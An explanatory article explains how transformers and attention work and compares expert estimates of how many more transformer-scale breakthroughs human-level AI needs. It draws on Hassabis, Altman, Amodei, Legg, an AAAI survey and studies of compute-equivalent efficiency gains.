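# How many more transformer-scale breakthroughs does human-level AI need?

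## What is a transformer, and what does human-level AI mean?

A transformer is a design for neural networks, the layered arithmetic behind most modern AI. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a faster and better way to translate between languages. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are still built around transformers. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the full range of cognitive abilities, though researchers disagree about what exactly that requires. Many expect that reaching it will take a few more breakthroughs, each about as important as the transformer.

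### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

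The layers multiply and add the vectors using a fixed set of numbers, the model's parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on a large amount of text, compares its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. The amount of calculation it takes is called compute, usually counted in FLOPs (single additions or multiplications).

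The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all the tokens before it)

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so some researchers call the loss log-perplexity. This model's perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

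### Recurrent networks

Before 2017, most systems that handled text used a recurrent neural network, typically a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a design from 1997. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, the hidden state, as a record of the earlier tokens. At step t it combines the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, with the new token to produce hₜ. An LSTM adds learned gates that control how much of the old record to keep.

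The graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, but this chain has to be computed in order. No processor can work out the thousandth hidden state until it has the 999th, so extra chips do little to speed up training on a single long document. Engineers can train on many separate texts side by side, but as Vaswani and colleagues point out, long texts take up so much memory that few of them fit at once.

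The chain also loses information along the way. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) altered the text that a trained LSTM used to predict the next word. Keeping only the last 150 words of context on a set of newspaper articles, or the last 250 on a set of Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 places back made no difference, but replacing them with unrelated text did, which suggests that the network retained the rough topic of the distant text but lost the word order. The models were small and trained on at most about two million words, so a much larger LSTM might reach further back, though changing the network's size within the study did not change its range.

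### Attention, step by step

Engineers had already found a partial remedy, called attention. Translation systems of the time had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation, and the decoder often had to rely on a single final summary of the source. Attention let it draw directly on the encoder's record for any source word. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) gained 5.0 points over systems without attention on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine translation overlaps with human ones. Their system was still recurrent. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and used only attention to relate tokens to one another.

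Suppose the text so far is "Maria lost her", each word is one token, and the model is updating its vector for "her". The example below uses the real procedure with made-up numbers.

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value holds the information that a token can pass on.
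2. It takes the query of "her" and the key of each token, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the two vectors point the same way. Say the results are 16 for "Maria", 8 for "lost" and 0 for "her" itself.
3. It divides each result by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. In the 2017 model dₖ was 64, so the divisor is 8 and the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0.
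4. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and they add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. It adds up the three value vectors in those proportions. The new vector for "her" now consists mostly of information from "Maria".

Stacking the queries, keys and values of all the tokens into tables Q, K and V puts the whole procedure into one line:

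Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Written this way, one multiplication of tables covers every token in the text at once, and GPUs are very good at multiplying tables. Without the division in step 3, the raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give "Maria" more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights leave training with almost no slope to follow, and that this was why unscaled attention did worse with long keys. The model computes the weights using parameters learned in training, so no programmer writes a rule that pronouns should draw on names.

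A transformer runs several of these attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. The base model of 2017 had eight, and a version with a single head and the same amount of computation scored 0.9 BLEU points worse than the best setting. After each attention step, a small ordinary network processes every token separately, and this pair of steps repeats six times in the encoder and six in the decoder. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each vector to mark its position. The decoder also blocks attention to later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. This lets the model be trained on its predictions at every position in a text at once, without seeing the answers. When it generates text, a transformer still produces one token at a time.

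Attention links any two tokens in one step, so the distance between them matters much less than in a recurrent network, where information from the first token reaches the thousandth through 999 successive updates. But attention has to compare every token with every other. For a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, the computation in an attention layer grows as n² × d, against n × d² for a recurrent layer. With d at 512, attention takes about a tenth as much computation as recurrence for a 50-token sentence and about ten times as much for a 5,000-token document. This quadratic growth is a main reason for developing designs that might replace attention.

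### What the 2017 paper found

Vaswani and colleagues trained on two standard collections of translated sentences, with 4.5 million pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. On one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, their base model took 12 hours to train and their big model took three and a half days. They compared the results with those of the best published systems, including GNMT and ConvS2S. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes GNMT, Google's own translator, as a recurrent network with eight LSTM layers in each half. ConvS2S handles tokens in parallel but relates distant ones only through a stack of layers. An ensemble in the table combines several trained models.

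| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Training compute, English–German (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The results are clearest for German. The big transformer scored 3.8 points more than a single GNMT model for the same estimated compute, and even the base model beat every ensemble. The French results were more mixed. The base model scored below all the earlier systems, and the paper gives two scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and results table and 41.0 in the body text. Both beat the earlier single models, but only 41.8 beats the ensembles. The compute figures are estimates, made by multiplying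 training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each. It would take a separate calculation to find how much more compute the older designs would have needed to catch up.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested the transformer outside translation, training a four-layer version to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences with only about 40,000 examples and little tuning. It scored 91.3, against 88.3 for a recurrent network of the kind then common in translation. A specialised parser scored 91.7 in one version and 93.3 in another, the best score in the comparison. Still, the transformer's result was an early sign of how general a design built for translation would turn out to be.

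### Architecture, training method and scaling

Developers can improve a model by changing its architecture, changing its training method or scaling it up, and much of the later disagreement about breakthroughs comes from confusing these. The architecture is the set of calculations the network performs and their order. The training method is the procedure that sets the parameters. Scaling means using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same design.

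GPT-3 is close to a pure case of scaling. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the transformer architecture of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, except that some layers limited attention to nearby tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the loss fell smoothly as compute grew. The larger models had new abilities. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest model got 64.3% right from an instruction alone and 71.2% when the prompt also contained some worked examples, with no change to its parameters. Such examples often helped larger models more than smaller ones.

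ChatGPT came from a change in training method. OpenAI (2022) started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it to imitate sample conversations written by people. It then had people rank alternative replies and used the rankings to train a second model to score replies. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial, error and reward, to make the chatbot's replies score higher.

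Reinforcement learning had a more striking effect in later reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the reasoning model o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 12%. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, but its post does not describe o1's architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes something closer to a controlled experiment, in which researchers applied only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The model made 16 attempts at each question and earned rewards for a correct final answer in the right format, with no human-written solutions to copy. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to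 77.9%, with no change to its architecture or number of parameters.

Architecture has changed less. Open models are the better evidence here because the strongest closed models come with few technical details. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a recent Chinese open model in full. M2 is a stack of 62 transformer layers with 229.9 billion parameters and full attention in every layer. Its developer, MiniMax, had tried a hybrid form of attention in an earlier model but returned to full attention. Unlike the 2017 transformer, M2 marks word order in another way and replaces the small network after each attention step with 256 alternatives. Only eight of these run for any given token, so about 4% of the parameters are active at a time. This "mixture of experts" design predates the transformer, and one of the systems that the transformer beat in 2017 already used it. The amount of training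 data has changed far more than the architecture. M2 trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as GPT-3.

The categories overlap. The transformer was an architectural advance, but much of its value came from making scaling practical, because it could use thousands of processors at once. A researcher who counts only new architectures can reasonably say that nothing since 2017 has matched the transformer, while one who also counts training methods has a good case for adding reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Two people could agree on every fact above and still differ on how many breakthroughs the field has had, and so on how many it needs. "Transformers are enough" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may mean that more scaling will do, or that the architecture can stay while the training changes completely.

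### What counts as human-level

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, defines human-level AI as a system that can show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including creativity and long-term planning. He said this in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He objected to what he called jagged intelligence, meaning systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make mistakes in elementary sums when the wording changes. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he proposed a test in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nobody can give this test to existing models, because their training text already contains the answer,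 and almost no human would pass it. Hassabis has kept the same definition while shortening his forecast from five to eight years in February to two to three years in an October 2026 interview that Mint reprinted.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder who helped popularise the term AGI, sets a lower bar. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, a definition similar to the one he gave earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that a higher bar would require things many people cannot do, even though we usually accept that those people have general intelligence. His "full AGI", which is roughly what Hassabis means by AGI, covers everything human minds can achieve, including new physical theories and great symphonies.

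Legg also proposes a test for what he calls minimal AGI. An AI would first attempt a large set of tasks on which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed, a team with full access to its inner workings would have a month or two to look for any ordinary cognitive task it could not do. The system would qualify only if the team found none. This is stricter than the word "minimal" suggests, because strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. In December 2025 Legg thought that AI systems still fell short, mainly in learning new skills over a long period and in reasoning about images. He expected the right kind of data to be enough to close some gaps, and changes to algorithms and architecture to be necessary for others.

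The choice between the two levels changes the forecast by several years. In the same interview, Legg put minimal AGI about two years away and full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Even when a test is named, the result can be disputed, because the score can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from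 one request to the next.

Legg thought the announcements were premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He has said that when he asks people why their AGI dates differ so much from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and that some of them expect much the same events as he does.

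## How many more breakthroughs do experts expect?

Few forecasters estimate how many more breakthroughs human-level AI needs. The best-known estimate, one or two, comes from Demis Hassabis. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made three statements on the subject that are hard to reconcile. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, sees no sign that existing methods will stop working. The table gives their estimates, the kind of advance each meant, and the date each gave for AGI.

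| Speaker and date | How many | What counts as one | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, December 2025 | One or two, as a guess | An advance on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo | In 5 to 10 years |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Probably one or two | A "really big" innovation | In 5 to 10 years |
| Hassabis, April 2026 | Even odds between none and one or two | A big idea | About 2030 |
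| Altman, January 2025 | None mentioned | Not specified | No date |
| Altman, February 2026 | One still to find, though AGI may not need it | An architecture as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM | By about 2028 |
| Altman, Forbes profile, 2026 | "A lot", but no big one | A "medium-sized" breakthrough | No date |
| Amodei, January 2025 | None mentioned | Not specified | In 2 to 3 years |

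### Hassabis: from one or two to even odds

At a conference in San Francisco in December 2025, Hassabis guessed that, in hindsight, AGI will have needed one or two more big breakthroughs. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes his standard for a big breakthrough, "a Transformer level or AlphaGo level type of breakthrough". AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, a top player of the board game Go, in 2016. Hassabis didn't count labs' ordinary progress, including progress in scaling, but he thought scaling would have to continue as well.

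A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Hassabis at Davos for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* and asked whether language models' failure to remember what they look up was a limit of the whole approach. Hassabis repeated that maybe one or two big breakthroughs were needed, and this time he named the areas: continual learning, more efficient memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would side with those who think it won't be. He was surer that language models would be part of AGI, and saw the only debate as whether they are "a key component or the only component."

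His definition of AGI all but requires some of these pieces. He told Kantrowitz that he considers learning synonymous with intelligence, and that "general" means being able to learn in any domain. By that definition, a model that stops learning once released is not AGI, whatever else it can do, so continual learning is a requirement almost by definition. He also included physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body, which he thought robots were still far from achieving. A forecaster with a less demanding definition could drop both requirements and expect fewer breakthroughs to be needed.

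By spring 2026, Demis Hassabis was less sure that anything big was missing. On 7 April he appeared on the 20VC podcast episode *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026). According to a transcript, he gave a 50/50 chance that the field still needs breakthroughs, perhaps in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Three weeks later he was interviewed at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. In StationLM's transcript, *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some incremental innovation, or that one or two big ideas might be left. He did not think there were more than that, and said "my betting is about 50-50".

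Taken literally, those odds give an expected 0.75 breakthroughs (0.5 × 1.5), assuming one and two are equally likely if any are missing. The December guess was closer to 1.5. Hassabis did not do this calculation, and his remarks were too casual to rely on heavily, but the estimate clearly fell.

The estimate of one or two more ideas is lower than the number of missing abilities. In the Y Combinator interview, Hassabis named four that he thought AGI would need: continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency across tasks. He expected some gaps to close without a big idea. When he plays chess against Gemini, Google's language model, it sometimes recognises a move as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays it anyway. He thought one or two tweaks might be enough to fix faults like this.

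Second-hand reports often leave out the odds that experts give. StationLM's summary, printed above its own transcript, describes the missing pieces as "likely 1-2 major innovations". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, which covers the 20VC interview, states that AGI requires several major advances, although Hassabis had given only even odds that any breakthrough was missing. A different 50% figure appears in John D. Cook's blog post *AGI, ASI, A∗I*, which quotes Hassabis describing DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation and betting that AGI will need both. That figure is how DeepMind divides its work, not a probability.

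His dates have moved too, though not always in the same direction:

| When Hassabis spoke | Forecast for AGI | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| 18 February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 |
| 7 April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 |
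| 29 April 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

The February figure comes from Demis Hassabis's speech in New Delhi, reported in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). The May figure comes from a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June.

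The October profile, which Mint reprinted, put Hassabis's previous estimate at three to five years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) called the history of his estimates disputed, because other outlets had reported longer ranges from Davos and New Delhi. The dates in the table resolve most of the conflict, since the longer ranges are from January and February, and three to five years matches what he was telling audiences by April and May. Between February and October, the near end of his range moved earlier by more than two years and the far end by more than four.

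Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links Hassabis's growing confidence partly to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multistep tasks using tools. It takes its list of what is missing from the Y Combinator interview, so the even odds from April are the best count to compare with the October date. Hassabis has also acknowledged using some urgent language this year to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so small changes in what he says may not mean much.

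### Altman: a new architecture, or many smaller steps

On 5 January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. VentureBeat (2025) gives its definition as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, while TIME gives it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The second definition is easier to meet than Hassabis's, since most paid work does not require a new theory of physics.

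Fourteen months later, a very different remark by Altman attracted attention. He had said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find," one that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus saw this as a significant retreat from Altman's January 2025 claim. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued in 2022 that scaling would not produce AGI and that the field would need new architectures, and he recalled that Altman had ridiculed him for it.

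The remark almost certainly comes from a talk on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford. Someone asked which area of AI today resembled OpenAI in 2016, undervalued but capable of rising suddenly. Altman answered in terms of research, betting on a new architecture. He said that models were finally smart enough to help people find one, and that he would look there for a "mega breakthrough".

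As an answer to that question, the remark is advice to students about a promising place to work. It leaves open whether AGI requires the new architecture, and Altman evidently thought it did not. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he said in the same talk that a current sophomore would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". A sophomore in February 2026 would normally graduate in 2028.

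Marcus's supporting evidence is also thin. He says insiders were losing faith in pure scaling, and cites Elon Musk's admission that his AI company, xAI, was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a new model at Meta. Both could have other causes.

Altman's remarks to Forbes are better evidence of a retreat. In its 2026 profile, he said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, "or very close to it". A few days later he called this a spiritual statement, not a literal one, and said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). He did not think it needed a big one.

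All three statements can be true together. A company may be confident of its route and still expect many medium-sized problems along it, and a new architecture may be worth finding because it makes AI better or cheaper, whether or not AGI depends on it. Marcus is right that Altman became more cautious. The January 2025 blog post gives the impression that mostly engineering remained, while needing "a lot" of breakthroughs of any size suggests more was left to do. But the architecture remark is weak evidence that Altman thinks AGI needs a transformer-scale breakthrough, and the Forbes remark is direct evidence that he does not.

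### Amodei: no wall in sight

Amodei has not given a number, but his forecasts leave little time for a long search. In a 2024 interview quoted on John D. Cook's blog, he said that eyeballing how fast capabilities were increasing suggested arrival by 2026 or 2027. At Davos in January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two or three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. That bar is lower than Hassabis's "all", and the exceptions allowed by "almost" could include much of what Hassabis considers missing.

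In March 2026 Amodei told a Morgan Stanley audience, "We don't see a wall." In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach takes this to be about reinforcement learning and giving models more computation while they answer, not about pretraining ever larger models. If that is right, Amodei is saying that the methods of 2026 are enough, which doesn't imply that the methods of 2020, when OpenAI built GPT-3 almost entirely by scaling, would have been.

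Extrapolating a trend also obscures the breakthroughs that contributed to it. Part of the rise in AI's abilities since 2020 came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so anyone who extends the curve assumes either that no more advances like that are needed or that they will keep arriving on time. According to the post on John D. Cook's blog, some people felt around the release of GPT-4 in 2023 that something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use followed. A researcher who said in 2023 that two more breakthroughs were needed could therefore say one more today without having changed their mind.

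Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, which implies that no more breakthroughs are needed. Shane Legg's view is harder to classify because he expects minimal AGI soon but allows for changes to architecture before then.

### Starting from a different foundation

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI and that researchers should build systems around world models instead. Hassabis named him in both the Davos and 20VC interviews as someone he disagrees with. Hassabis may also want world models, but he expects engineers to build them on top of today's large models, whereas LeCun would replace those models. LeCun's position is hard to express as a number of breakthroughs because a replacement would have to match everything language models can already do and also supply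 what they lack. That is a much larger job than adding one part, even if it starts from a single idea.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is also sceptical of language models as a foundation for human-level AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that they learn to imitate what people write, and that intelligence comes from acting and learning from the results.

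People often group Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, with these two, and Marcus groups him with LeCun, but Sutskever's remarks are more limited. At a conference in December 2024 he said that "pre-training as we know it will end", because there is only one internet and the supply of text is not growing. Later, in a remark quoted on John D. Cook's blog, he doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything. Both remarks are about what scale can do, and neither implies that researchers should abandon current neural networks. Dubach interprets Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a bet that the next leap needs a new architecture. Investors valued the company at $32 billion when it had about 20 employees and no revenue.

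Marcus calls for new architectures but doesn't say how many. He lists Hassabis, along with LeCun, among those no longer on board with pure scaling. That is fair, since Hassabis leaned towards the view in a January interview that one or two more breakthroughs were needed. But Hassabis also said in that interview that he was sure large models would be a key component of AGI. This is his main disagreement with LeCun, and grouping them together obscures it.

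A few people give larger numbers. Altman said "a lot," though he was counting smaller steps. John Carmack, the video-game programmer who founded a company to work on AGI, has said a handful of insights are missing, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, declined to give a number, saying "it's hard to know what we need" in another of the remarks on John D. Cook's blog.

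### What a survey of researchers found

Almost everyone quoted so far has something to gain from their answer. On 20VC, Hassabis credited Google's labs with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry and predicted that labs able to invent new ideas would gain an advantage as the old ones were exhausted. His company would therefore benefit if human-level AI needs one more breakthrough. Altman and Amodei raise very large sums to scale up methods they already have, and Marcus has a public record to defend.

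A survey dilutes the interests of individual experts, although it has problems of its own. The most cited one accompanies a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and the survey gathered the views of 475 others (AIhub, 2025). The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

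The Decoder's headline presented the result as scepticism about language models, but the survey referred to "current approaches", which is broader and vaguer. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, both while the panel was working. Some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as a current approach, while others may have seen it as the kind of new idea that scaling would need. The answers also don't distinguish researchers who thought AGI was one modest idea away from those who thought it needed ten major breakthroughs, because both would have chosen "unlikely".

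The researcher Teun van der Weij noted that 67% of respondents were academics and 19%, or about 90 people, worked for companies. About 114 respondents did not choose either of the "unlikely" answers, so most of the company researchers could have disagreed with the majority. Company researchers see the largest models before release, but academics have less money at stake in scaling. Respondents were not especially devoted to AGI either, since 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

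The panel of 24 was more specific than the survey. According to The Decoder, it found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, lack the structured memory for events that people have, reason weakly about causes and interact little with the real world. Much of this is also on Hassabis's list, so he and the panel seem to agree fairly closely about what was missing. A large part of the difference between "unlikely" and "50-50" comes from how hard each expects the gaps to be to close. The rest may be due to timing, since the survey is more than a year and a half old and Hassabis's estimate has moved a long way since then.

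### Why the numbers do not add up

Hassabis's yardstick combines two kinds of advance. The transformer was a new architecture, while AlphaGo was a new way of training and combining parts that mostly existed already. DeepMind took neural networks of a type already common in image recognition, trained them to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and improved them with reinforcement learning. It then used them to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game by sampling. Hassabis described AlphaGo to Kantrowitz as a hybrid system.

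He therefore has a broad idea of what the next breakthrough might be, which also affects how he sees recent progress. At Y Combinator he described the reasoning modes of today's leading models as aspects of what AlphaGo pioneered "coming back now", so he may count them as a new use of an old breakthrough. Altman spoke only about architecture at Stanford, and in Forbes he described the size of the breakthroughs needed but not their kind.

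Experts differ on what they would count as a breakthrough. If a lab found a training procedure that let an ordinary transformer keep learning after release, Hassabis could count it as one of the one or two breakthroughs he expects. The new architecture Altman expects would still be undiscovered, Marcus could still call for one, and the AAAI respondents would have to decide whether the procedure was a current approach. If another lab replaced attention with something that needed far less compute but had the same abilities and weaknesses, Altman could reasonably claim he was right, but all four of Hassabis's gaps would still be open.

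## How have past breakthroughs of this size been identified?

Hassabis's standard, an advance on the level of the transformer, is useful only if people can tell how big an advance the transformer was. Researchers judge the size of an advance by calculating how much training compute a new technique saves, by checking whether it caused a sudden jump in a long-running trend, or by listing, years later, the advances that turned out to matter. These three methods give different answers about the transformer and very different counts of past breakthroughs.

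### Measuring the compute saved

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match its performance. If an old design needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a new design needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3.

Experiments on LSTMs and transformers provide a more realistic example. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both on the same collection of web text. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss down to zero, and the team put the floor at 1.9. Above that floor, the loss of each design followed a simple curve as training compute C increased:

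loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The LSTM had an A of 39.7 and an α of 0.067, and the transformer had an A of 86.2 and an α of 0.093. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows, so ten times the compute removes about 14% of the loss above the floor for an LSTM and about 19% for a transformer.

To find the gain at a loss of 5.3:

1. Subtract the floor of 1.9, which leaves 3.4.
2. Rearrange the formula to get the compute each design needs: C = (A / 3.4)^(1/α).
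3. For the LSTM this is (39.7 / 3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.
4. For the transformer it is (86.2 / 3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.
5. Divide the first by the second. The gain is about 7.

Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 for this comparison. Rounding in the published constants is enough to explain the difference, because dividing by such a small α magnifies tiny errors. The same steps at lower losses give much larger gains:

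| Loss | Compute for transformer (FLOPs) | Compute for LSTM (FLOPs) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | About 7 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | About 25 |
| 3.9 | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | About 60 |
| 3.4 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | About 200 |

The last two rows extend the curves beyond the models the team trained. If the two designs had the same α, the gain would be the same in every row, and researchers would call it scale-independent. The transformer's α is larger, so its gain grows with scale instead of having a single size. Each halving of the loss above the floor multiplies the gain by about 18.

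Even at a fixed budget, the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM depends on which model gets that budget. On these curves, a transformer needs about 340 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOPs, but an LSTM needs about 3,200 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOPs. The second ratio is larger because the transformer reaches a lower loss, where the compute gap is wider.

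### Published estimates for the transformer

The first calculations of this kind came from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much less compute a newer system needed to match an older one's performance. Their main example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months.

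Compute efficiency improved faster in translation. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, a recurrent translator from 2014, with 61 times less compute, and matched GNMT, which was only a year older, with 9 times less. Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress because it only measures how much less compute a new system needs to do what an old one already did, and leaves out abilities that no earlier system had. They guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, but nobody tried it, so this reduction was never observed.

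In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a single formula relating loss to model size, amount of data and publication date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, so the pace is quite uncertain.

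To isolate the transformer's effect, they added a factor to the formula that applied to the 103 transformers in their data but not to the 127 other models. The factor lowered the loss by 4.6%, which is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Because the factor is the same for small and large models, the method can capture little of any gain that grows with scale. The estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOPs to 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. This limitation is probably one reason the estimate is so much lower than most of the others.

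| Study | What it compares with the transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | All other designs in the data, at 10²⁵ FLOPs | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT, on translation | 9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at a loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq, on translation | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at 2017 levels of compute | 77 |
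| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at 2023 levels of compute | 352 |

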